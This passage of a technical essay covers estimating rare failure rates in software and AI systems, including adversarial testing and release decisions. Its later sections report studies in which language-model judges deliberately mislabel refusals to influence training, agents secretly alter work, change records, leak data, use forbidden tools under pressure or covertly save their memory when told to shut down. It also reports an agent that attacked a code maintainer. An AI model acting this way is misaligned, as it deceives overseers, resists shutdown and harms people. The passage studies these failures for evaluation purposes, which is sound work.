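
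Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by calculating the time to the first failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running continuously would take about 114 years to produce one failure.

Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because common faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the test record from before the repair no longer fully applies.

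### Prior evidence, design and faster testing

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini represent this knowledge with a gamma distribution for the failure rate, which has two adjustable parameters, a and b. The chance of no failure in the next t hours becomes

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Suppose an observer concludes, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has a 50% chance of running for another million hours without failing. With prior parameters a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, the observer must already have put the chance of a failure-free million hours at 45.8% before the test. The test raises it by only about four percentage points, so almost all the confidence comes from the observer's prior belief.

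A good record on earlier projects provides some of that confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and we had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. The calculation assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed way to measure similarity.

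Arguments from a system's design can give stronger evidence. A bridge that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one, so civil engineers can build in a safety margin. Software lacks this continuity, and a program can handle an extreme input correctly but fail on a moderate one. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the proof may contain an error, and the specification may not match the real world.

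Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that proofs and good practice are better evidence that software has no faults than that it has a particular low failure rate. If engineers are justifiably 99% sure that a program has no faults, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail because of a fault, however long it runs.

Accelerated testing works for systems that receive inputs slowly. If each test takes R hours, the system receives K inputs per hour, and P is the target failure probability for a mission of t hours, Butler and Finelli give the expected time to the first failure as

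test time ≈ RKt / P

For a one-in-a-billion target over ten hours and tests that take a tenth of a second, they calculated these times:

| Inputs in operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs per second, so it does not benefit. Slower systems also tend to take longer to process each input, so the lower rows are optimistic.

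Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment reproduces operation correctly and whether the software that checks the answers can be trusted. They also said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the strongest claim engineers can support depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

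### Changes in use

A system's failure probability can change even if its software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The rarer a failure is, the more a small change can multiply its rate. If ageing sensors increased the standard deviation of the ten-reading car's errors from 1 to 1.2, the collision rate would rise about 37 times, to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ per trip. A company that had seen ten or eleven collisions in ten million trips should then expect about 386 in the next ten million.

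A language model's failure rate can change more abruptly, because a new feature or a popular new use can make a rare kind of prompt common. If a model always fails on one kind of prompt, and that kind grows from one in a million prompts to one in 1,000, the failure becomes 1,000 times as frequent. Replaying older conversations would not reveal such a change.

### Inputs chosen on purpose

Past frequency is an even poorer guide when people look for failures. If attackers supply a share r of all inputs and succeed with a probability s, the failure rate is

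(1 − r) × P(fail) + r × s

Suppose ordinary inputs cause a failure once in a million uses. If one input in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time, the overall rate is about 11 failures per million uses, and attacks cause ten of them. Once an attacker shares a working input, others can copy it, so both the share of inputs that come from attackers and their success rate may rise quickly.

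*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment on an artificial dataset with many dimensions. The model failed on fewer than one random input in 100 million, yet an attacker could reliably find errors. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that a set of inputs can have a probability of exactly zero under random sampling and still be easy for an attacker to find. For security, how easily errors can be found and repeated matters more than how much of the input space they occupy.

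An attack test can also be unrealistic. Much of the research that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed allowed the attacker to make only tiny changes to an image, such as a photograph of a stop sign. A real attacker who wanted self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend starting with what a real attacker could do:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
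|---|---|
| A given input with an invisible change | no convincing real case found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | a pirated broadcast altered to avoid a copyright filter |
| Anything that would not look suspicious | a disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| Anything that carries the required content | spam or malware |
| Anything at all | an attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

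They then tested an image classifier with one of the best defences against tiny changes. In each attempt, they drew a random line across a handwritten digit, which left it readable. The median number of attempts needed to fool the classifier was six, and the attack needed no knowledge of the classifier's internals. A test limited to tiny changes would have made the classifier look much safer than it was.

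Goodfellow also warns against assuming that attackers are always present. In one comparison of image classifiers, the defended model was better overall than the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of the kind tested.

Later work supports both concerns. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six types of attack it examined could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely be able to get. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews reported attacks, including whether the attacker had an easier way to achieve the same goal.

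*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have no meaningful way to limit which attacks on language models they should consider. For image classifiers, limiting how much an attacker could change the image at least made results comparable. A harmful response from a language model is unacceptable whatever prompt produced it, so the attacker can use any prompt. The paper also reports that people were still better than automated methods at finding the most effective attacks, so an attacker's success rate in an automated test may be well below what a skilled person could achieve.

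### Testing sensitivity to the model

The simplest check on an environment model is to change one assumption and recalculate, as in the table of correlations. With importance sampling, engineers can often do this without new simulations by keeping the runs drawn from the proposal, q, and replacing the weight p(x)/q(x) with p′(x)/q(x), where p′ is the changed model. The result is reliable only if q often produces the failures that matter under p′. For example, runs with ten moderate errors would be of little use for estimating the failure probability under a model in which collisions come from one huge error.

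A more demanding check is to find the highest failure probability across a family of models. Lam and Mottet assume only that the tail is convex, meaning that the probability density falls more and more slowly. All common families of distributions have tails like this. The method uses three numbers at a threshold a below the failure point: the probability β of exceeding a, the density η at a, and the rate ν at which the density falls there.

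A convex density cannot drop below the straight line that continues its slope at a. The area under that line until it reaches zero is η²/(2ν), so at least this much probability must lie close to a. If the line reaches zero before 15, the rest gives an upper limit for the ten-reading car:

P(sum > 15) ≤ β − η²/(2ν)

Using exact values from the original normal model gives these limits:

| Threshold, a | Trips above it in a record of 10,000 | Upper limit on failure probability | Compared with the normal model |
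|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 950 times |
| 12 | 0.7 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 times |

Even if the company knew the distribution perfectly up to a sum of 12, it could not claim a failure probability of one in a million without assuming more about the tail. In practice it would also have to estimate β, η and ν from its record, which it could hardly do at a threshold of 12, because less than one trip is expected above that.

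*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (Bai, Lam and Zhang, 2023) developed this approach and compared it with standard extreme-value methods. If the assumptions about the tail and the estimates at the threshold are all correct with 95% confidence, the upper limit holds with at least 95% confidence. In the paper's numerical examples, the limits were correct more often than those from extreme-value methods, but looser.

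The result depends heavily on which models the engineer allows. If each of the ten errors is normal but they can be related in any way, the car's failure probability is at most about 17%. The highest 17% of values from a standard normal distribution average 1.5, so ten errors could not sum to more than 15 on a larger share of trips. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) uses less extreme data to choose the family of allowed models, so that the worst-case tail risk grows at the same rate as the true tail risk further into the tail.

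Some checks do not need probabilities. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of departures from the expected environment under which it still meets its requirement. A departure might be an operator's mistake or a lost message. Engineers can use this definition to compare two designs that are both safe under normal conditions, without knowing how often the departures occur.

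## Can an improbable failure reveal a common fault?

A failure that would almost never happen in operation can still reveal a common fault, because ordinary conditions may trigger the same fault. To check whether they do, engineers can simplify the example, identify the features that cause the failure and estimate how often those features occur. Experiments on image classifiers linked errors caused by small, deliberately chosen changes to frequent errors under random noise. Language models sometimes act harmfully in tests that use artificial scenarios, but these tests do not measure how often similar situations arise, and researchers disagree about how much the results reveal about ordinary behaviour.

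### One fault, many failures

A fault is a defect in a system, such as a programming error or a bad habit that a model learned in training. One fault can cause many different failures, and a search may return one of the least likely of them.

Suppose the ten-reading car has a bug that stops it from braking whenever its last two readings are both too high by more than 2. A search that pushes every reading error to its limit still returns a collision with ten errors of 5. The last two errors both exceed 2 on about one trip in 1,900, but an engineer might dismiss the result because conditions as extreme as those the search returned occur on only about 5 in 10⁴⁸ trips. In ten million trips, the company should expect about 5,200 collisions from the bug, compared with ten or eleven from the original cause.

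### From one example to a failure mode

The engineer can get from the example to the fault in four steps:

1. Simplify the example. Return each unusual condition to its normal value, run the simulation again, and keep the change if the system still fails.
2. Vary the remaining features one at a time to see how far each can change before the failure disappears.
3. Sample around the simplified example, changing several features together, to find combinations that the second step missed.
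4. Estimate the probability of the whole failure mode under the environment model.

In the car example, the collision still happens when the engineer sets the first eight errors to zero, but setting either of the last two to zero prevents it. When the engineer lowers each of these two separately from 5, the collision disappears at 2. The engineer then draws both errors uniformly between 0 and 4 and takes the others from the environment model. About a quarter of these runs end in a collision, nearly always with both errors above 2.

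That quarter comes from the uniform draws, so the fourth step needs importance sampling or ordinary Monte Carlo. Shifting the mean of the last two errors to 2 and weighting the results estimates the probability with a relative standard error of 10% in about 1,000 runs, compared with about 193,000 for ordinary Monte Carlo.

The order of simplification can change the answer. If the engineer sets the errors to zero starting with the tenth, the car still collides when only the first four remain, because they are 5 each and sum to 20. The engineer then finds the original, much rarer kind of collision and misses the programming error. Simplifying the same example in several orders is therefore worthwhile.

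In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of a failure in a language model. They had noticed that a model acting as a judge sometimes mislabelled records of other models' behaviour. They gave judges 18 records in which a model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no.

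The researchers then changed only the sentence about what would happen to the label. With a warning that developers would use the correct label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. The share fell to 27.8% without the warning and to 16.7% when the wrong label would discourage refusals. The stated consequence therefore caused most of the errors. A stricter definition of following an instruction reduced the share to 6.7%, but Mythos Preview then gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls.

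The fault also appeared in a longer task, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran complete audits of another model and then labelled the results. It gave the wrong label in all ten runs with the original warning and in none with the reversed warning. These experiments identify a cause but leave out the fourth step. Lynch and colleagues selected records about subjects on which Claude models tend to take a moral position, so the percentages do not estimate how often judges mislabel ordinary records.

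### Image classifiers and random noise

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, often by a change too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether such examples were as strange as they seemed.

Suppose we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

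d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. This is the first-order reliability formula solved for distance, with β = d/σ.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy is much farther away, at σ√n for an image with n pixel values. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, have 3,072 values, so the typical distance is about 5.54, roughly 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Random noise would practically never produce that exact error, but the error belongs to a region that contains one noisy copy in 100.

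Ford and colleagues tested this relation on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one case, a classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

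They also used a theorem that frequent errors in noise imply nearby adversarial examples, whatever the shape of the boundary. For example, if a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. Inferring frequent errors from one nearby example requires a nearly flat boundary. In the three-car example, the small box and the flat boundary had the same most-likely failure but very different failure rates.

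Training on adversarial examples reduced errors on noisy images, and training on noisy images made adversarial examples harder to find, which is further evidence that the two kinds of failure are linked. However, one model trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits became more resistant to small changes but no more accurate on noisy images. Both kinds of training also made classifiers less accurate on images with simulated fog or low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, training on adversarial examples reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

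Tests with random noise also identified defences that stopped the search from finding errors without removing them. Several published defences hid the information the search relied on, and none of those tested improved accuracy on noisy images. Ordinary image processing could be just as damaging as noise. One classifier was 57% accurate on very noisy images but only 10% accurate after standard JPEG compression, a change people could hardly see.

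The link does not always hold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task in which the correct boundary between classes was known. With training that approximated unlimited data, errors on ordinary test images were usually near that boundary, where people also found the images difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the search was limited to images that could occur in the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most of the original adversarial errors therefore revealed faults that ordinary images in that task would not trigger.

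### Artificial scenarios for language models

Tests for agentic misalignment place a language model in a simulated job where it can disobey its instructions to pursue a goal of its own. The situation is usually improbable, and the question is whether the behaviour depends on the situation's unusual details.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. The researchers looked for the most concerning actions a model might attempt if it had the opportunity. They deliberately did not assess how likely such opportunities were or whether the actions would succeed. A Claude model conducted most of the tests, starting from 250 prompts. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are meaningless because they depend heavily on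 the choice of prompts, but say that clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour.

In one test, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about unfair distribution. The Claude model running the test had told GPT-4.1 that it had full autonomy, and later added a file of press contacts to a tool's output. We would need versions of the test without these details to know whether GPT-4.1 would have contacted the press anyway.

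Lynch and colleagues ran later models 20 times in each of several fixed scenarios. Three of them give these results:

| Scenario | Harmful action | Highest count in 20 runs | Models that never did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI researcher objects to an experiment | secretly alters the work | 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 12 |
| A company founder hides a payment to himself | changes company records | 20, DeepSeek V4 | 2 of 13 |
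| An assistant believes its employer misreported a safety test | sends confidential information outside | 3, Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 13 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 74%. This interval describes chance variation between runs of one scenario, which the researchers developed partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against using the counts to rank models. A model with a low count might fail more often in a scenario developed for it.

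Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, used a much larger set, with 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. Each offers the model a safe tool and a forbidden one that would complete the same task. The safe tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer. The score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point:

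| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Some of the increase under pressure may come from more chances to fail, since a test with pressure can last 13 rounds instead of one. But many of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message.

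The last column gives better evidence of a common fault. Sehwag and colleagues changed only the tool's name and kept the explicit warnings about its consequences, yet the average score rose by 17 percentage points. Several models had apparently relied on an alarming name to recognise danger. The change made failures more frequent, and it also made the scenarios more ordinary, because real tools seldom have such names.

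PropensityBench does not measure how often such situations arise, so none of these scores is a failure rate in use. Suppose a model uses the forbidden tool in 46.9% of these situations. It will do so about five times per million tasks if the situations make up one task in 100,000, and 469 times if they make up one in 1,000.

### The critics' case and the reply

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that tests of this kind reveal little about how readily a model acts harmfully or how often it would do so in the real world. It compares these tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One researcher, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim's signs.

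Artificial scenarios can prompt a model in a similar way. In a well-known test, a model blackmailed an employee after finding evidence of his affair in an email. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario pressured the model strongly and blocked other ways to reach its goal. The model might not behave the same way in a less contrived setting. They also compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour when playing a gangster does not predict how he will behave at home.

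Another objection is that researchers may misinterpret the failure. They may instruct a model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut down, then describe its failure to shut down as resistance. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If the model wavers equally in both cases, the fault is a general difficulty with conflicting instructions. That would be less sinister than a wish to survive, but it could affect far more everyday tasks.

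The researchers who run these tests have a different aim. Sehwag and colleagues want to know what a model would do if it had dangerous abilities, and Lynch and colleagues want to identify failures before developers give agents more authority. On this view, an improbable situation is worth testing because it may become common later or cause great harm when it occurs.

This answers the objection that the situations are rare, but not the objection that the behaviour may depend on artificial details. If it does, a model's score would be a poor guide to real situations of the same general kind. In the scenario about a misreported safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed information more often in earlier versions, which had a more active human intermediary. After the researchers revised the scenario, it did so in none of 20 runs. Because results can be this sensitive to details, researchers need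 to test many versions of a scenario, including some with a legitimate way to reach the goal.

Later studies have addressed some of the criticism. The experiments on judges had proper control conditions, and PropensityBench compares the same models with and without pressure. But PropensityBench blocks the safe option in every scenario, so it cannot show how often a model would choose the forbidden tool when the safe one worked. Searches limited to realistic prompts, such as those for the propensity bound, avoid some of this artificiality.

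### The MJ Rathbun case

Researchers sometimes cite real incidents as evidence that these scenarios are not far-fetched. Lynch and colleagues describe the case of an AI agent called MJ Rathbun as a real-world warning sign. In February 2026, an account linked to the agent proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh calls it the first case of its kind outside testing and says the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code.

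The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a social experiment and had switched the agent between several AI models. The AI Incident Database lists the model involved as unknown, so the incident cannot be attributed to any particular model. It is also uncertain who did what. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* calls Rathbun an alleged agent and notes that people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents.

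If the agent acted on its own, the case shows that this behaviour can occur without a researcher arranging the situation. The trigger was also ordinary, since maintainers often reject proposed code. But estimating how often the behaviour occurs requires a count of the occasions on which it could have occurred, and no such count is available here.

Even with that count, one incident would give only a rough estimate. Suppose agents had received 100,000 similar rejections and this was the only attack. The estimated rate would be one in 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. The calculation also assumes that no attack went unreported and that the period was chosen independently of the incident. Unreported attacks would make the estimate too low, but here people became interested in the rate because an attack had happened, which tends to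 make the estimate too high.

Replaying the incident with the same model and instructions could show which features caused it. Lynch and colleagues built a scenario inspired by the case, but in theirs the operator told Gemini to shut down, and Gemini secretly saved a copy of its memory files. Rathbun attacked a maintainer over rejected code, which is a different failure, so their scenario does not show how readily an agent would repeat that attack.

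## Which rare failures should be repaired, and which should stop a release?

A failure is worth repairing if the harm it would cause across all real use outweighs the cost and risks of the repair. That harm depends on the failure's probability, exposure and severity. A one-in-a-million failure can be urgent in a large fleet, and engineers can reasonably leave a daily failure unrepaired if it does little damage. Release decisions are hardest for failures that could kill many people at once, because people disagree about whether to give these failures more weight than their expected harm alone would justify. Aviation rules set a numerical limit on probability for each level of severity. Press reports of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 included no failure rates.

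### One collision every 19 days

Suppose a company's ten-reading cars make 50,000 trips a day, each with a failure probability of 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. The company should expect about one collision every 19 days, or about 19 in a year of 18.25 million trips.

The search that minimised robustness returned a collision with ten errors of 5. Conditions at least that extreme occur on about 5 in 10⁴⁸ trips, so the fleet would meet them about once every 10⁴⁰ years. An engineer who considered only that probability would leave the car as it is, and the fleet would then have a collision every three weeks.

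To compare the collisions with the cost of preventing them, the company can calculate

expected loss = number of trips × failure probability × average harm per failure

If a collision costs $300,000 on average, counting injuries and deaths, the expected loss is about $5.75 million a year. Better sensors that reduced the standard deviation of each error from 1 to 0.9 would lower the failure probability to about 6.8 × 10⁻⁸. The fleet would then have about 1.2 collisions a year, and the company would save about $5.4 million annually.

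Whether the sensors are worth buying depends on how many trips each car makes. They save about 30 cents per trip, or about $2,700 a year for a fleet car that makes 25 trips a day and $300 a year for a private car that makes 1,000 trips a year. The main cost of a software repair is the same for one car or a million, so the total number of trips across all cars matters more.

### Expected loss and extra weight for disasters

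Suppose one failure is expected to cause ten separate accidents over a decade, each killing one person, and another has a 10% chance of causing a single accident that kills 100. The expected loss is ten deaths in both cases, so a company that follows expected loss would pay the same to prevent either.

Some safety rules give the single large accident more weight. A Dutch guideline for hazardous installations divides the tolerated frequency of an accident by 100 for every tenfold rise in deaths. This amounts to multiplying frequency by the square of the number of deaths. By that measure, the ten small accidents score 10 and the possible disaster scores 1,000.

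The case for expected loss is that it prevents the most harm for a given budget. If the same money could prevent either ten expected deaths in small accidents or five in a disaster, giving extra weight to disasters may mean spending it on the disaster, and on average five more people would die. The size of the extra weight is also hard to justify, because the facts about the accidents don't determine whether to square the number of deaths, cube it or use it unchanged.

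One reason to give a disaster extra weight is that the company gets no earlier failures to learn from. A company with 19 collisions a year will notice the pattern within months and can repair the cause, so the harm over ten years may be much smaller than the forecast. A disaster can also bankrupt the company before the victims receive compensation, or destroy something that nobody can replace. The decision about a disaster also usually depends on a very small probability, and those are the hardest to estimate.

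A careful calculation of expected loss can include much of this. The company can count the later consequences of a disaster, allow for repairs after small accidents, and use an upper limit for the probability instead of the best estimate. The remaining disagreement is over the ethical question of whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents.

A rule that forbade every release with any chance of disaster would forbid nearly all releases. A precautionary rule therefore needs a limit below which a risk is acceptable, and it must also take into account the harm that a delay would do. If a self-driving car is safer than the drivers it would replace, delaying its release means more people will die in crashes.

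### Adams's analysis of IBM software faults

Repairing a failure can improve a system's reliability by too little to notice. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of the company's fault records. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) points out that these records were unusual because they showed how much customers had used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine usage. Most fault records leave out usage, so they cannot show how often a fault causes trouble.

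Adams assumed that each fault causes problems at random, at its own rate per unit of running time. Those rates varied enormously. Littlewood and Strigini cite his finding that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Suppliers learn of such faults because many machines run the same software. If 10,000 installations run it continuously, a 5,000-year fault will appear about twice a year among them. The supplier therefore receives regular reports of the fault, although any one customer has only a 0.2% chance of encountering it in ten years.

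Adams found that most of the benefit of installing repairs in advance came from a small number of high-rate faults, which appeared early in the software's life. Once the software had accumulated hundreds of months of total use, a typical customer seemed better off repairing most faults only when they caused a problem.

Repairing a rare fault can cause more problems than it prevents, because repairs can contain mistakes. Suppose each repair has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the customer will meet within ten years. Over those ten years, repairing a fault that the customer would meet once every 5,000 years would prevent an average of 0.002 problems and cause 0.01, five times as many.

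This result depends on the original fault and the new one causing similar harm. If the original could release radiation from a medical machine and the new one would only misprint a report, the repair would still be worthwhile. The result also applies only to an average customer. A customer whose work triggers the original fault every week should install the repair immediately.

Adams's records also show that a large system improves slowly with testing. The chance that random tests miss a given fault falls exponentially with the number of tests. But a large system has faults with very different rates, and Adams found that the chance of a failure on the t-th test falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant. Halving the failure rate therefore takes about as much further testing as the system has already had.

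### Looking for faults or following expected use

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of choosing tests. Operational testing is Monte Carlo sampling from the operational profile, another name for the environment model. In debug testing, testers choose inputs they think will cause failures, as in falsification and red-teaming.

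Their measure was the failure probability that remains after the testers have repaired everything they found. They divided the failing inputs into failure regions, each of which contains the inputs that one repair would fix. Region i has a failure rate, qᵢ, which is the chance that an input in real use falls within it. It also has a detection rate, dᵢ, which is the chance that one debug test does. The expected failure probability after T tests is

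debug testing: sum of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

operational testing: sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ

Each region adds to the sum its failure rate multiplied by the chance that every test missed it. Operational testing finds each region at the same rate as users would, so it concentrates on the regions that matter most in use.

Consider a program with one large failure region, which causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, and 1,000 small ones, each of which causes a failure once in a billion uses. Suppose a debug test has a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting any particular region, large or small. After 10,000 tests of each kind the results would be:

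| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of regions repaired | 95 | 1 |
| Failure probability before testing | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Expected failure probability after repairs | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The debug testers would make 95 times as many repairs but probably leave the program almost as unreliable as before. Frankl and colleagues call this the debugger's nightmare. A count of repaired failures would make the debug testers look far more successful.

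Debug testing does better when testers have good intuitions about the large regions. Frankl and colleagues give an example with one large region, which causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, and 19 small ones, which each cause a failure once in 10,000. The debug testers divide their tests equally among 20 parts of the input space, one for each region. A test aimed at the large region finds it 5% of the time, but a test aimed at a small region finds it only once in 100,000 attempts.

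| Tests | Remaining failure probability, debug testing | Remaining failure probability, operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

Debug testing improves the program more at first because it finds the large region sooner. It then adds almost no further improvement, while operational testing keeps finding small regions. Frankl and colleagues suggest combining methods at different stages, but a tester cannot tell when best to switch, because that depends on which failures remain.

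The cost of a test also matters. For a program with a single, fairly small failure region, debug testing leaves the program more reliable if

d × number of debug tests > q × number of operational tests

A debug test that takes ten times as much work to write and check is worthwhile only if it is more than ten times as likely to find the failure.

When a system already fails very rarely, operational testing will find almost nothing, so debug testing is the only real hope of improving it further. Even if debug testing succeeds, the testers need a separate estimate under the operational profile to show how reliable the system has become.

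The model assumes that testers notice every failure, that every repair works and that no repair introduces a new failure. It also leaves out severity, although Frankl and colleagues note that testers could apply the same analysis separately to failures of each level of severity. Testers would then not have to weigh a rare failure that kills someone against a common one that makes a page load slowly.

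### Repairs that add failures

A repair can also be too narrow. Frankl and colleagues warn that testers may fix only the part of a failure region near the test that exposed it. This mistake is easy to make when a search returns extreme conditions.

Suppose the engineers add a second sensor after the search finds the collision with ten errors of 5. The car now brakes whenever the two sensors show that a distance reading is more than 4 too high. This prevents that collision, but only about 5% of the car's collisions involve an error that large, so the fleet would have about one fewer collision a year.

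The new rule would also make the car brake on about one trip in 3,200, or about 5,800 times a year. Nearly all of these trips would have ended safely without the braking. If the vehicle behind hit the car in one of every 1,000 such cases, the repair would cause about six collisions a year and prevent one.

If the engineers only replayed the original failure, this repair would look successful. They need to re-estimate the repaired car's failure probability, counting the new kind of collision. The weighted runs from the old car may not be enough, because a proposal centred on large positive errors could miss collisions that the repair caused.

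The full cost of a repair includes the engineers' time, new tests, any loss of useful functions, the expected harm from new failures and the delay to other work. A team that spends a month on a failure with an expected loss of $100 a year may postpone a repair that would save thousands.

### Aviation limits for each level of severity

Civil aviation has rules that connect tolerable probability to severity. The US regulation for the systems of large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1309, divides failure conditions by their effects and requires the worst ones to be rarest. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B gives numerical limits, as an average probability per flight hour:

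| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the regulation | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

Each limit applies to one failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, rather than to one exact sequence of events. An applicant must therefore add up the probabilities of the different sequences that could cause that condition.

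The European guidance, AMC 25.1309, explains where the strictest limit came from. Historically, large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

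The reasoning also depends on exposure. If 1,000 aeroplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours. A failure condition at the catastrophic limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once during the fleet's life.

The limits fall by a factor of 100 at each step. Whether this gives extra weight to disasters depends on how much the number of deaths rises. If a hazardous failure kills two people and a catastrophic one kills 150, deaths rise 75-fold, so the limits roughly follow expected loss. For an aeroplane with 20 people on board, deaths rise only tenfold, so the rule is about ten times stricter than expected loss would require.

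The regulation also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, even if an engineer calculates that the failure will almost never happen. This protects against errors in the calculation, although a shared cause can still make two supposedly separate parts fail together.

Regulators require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would be more severe. They do not ask applicants to show by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours, because that would take far too long. The industry standard DO-178C has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Meeting level A is evidence of careful work, but it does not measure the failure rate.

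### Hazard classes for cars

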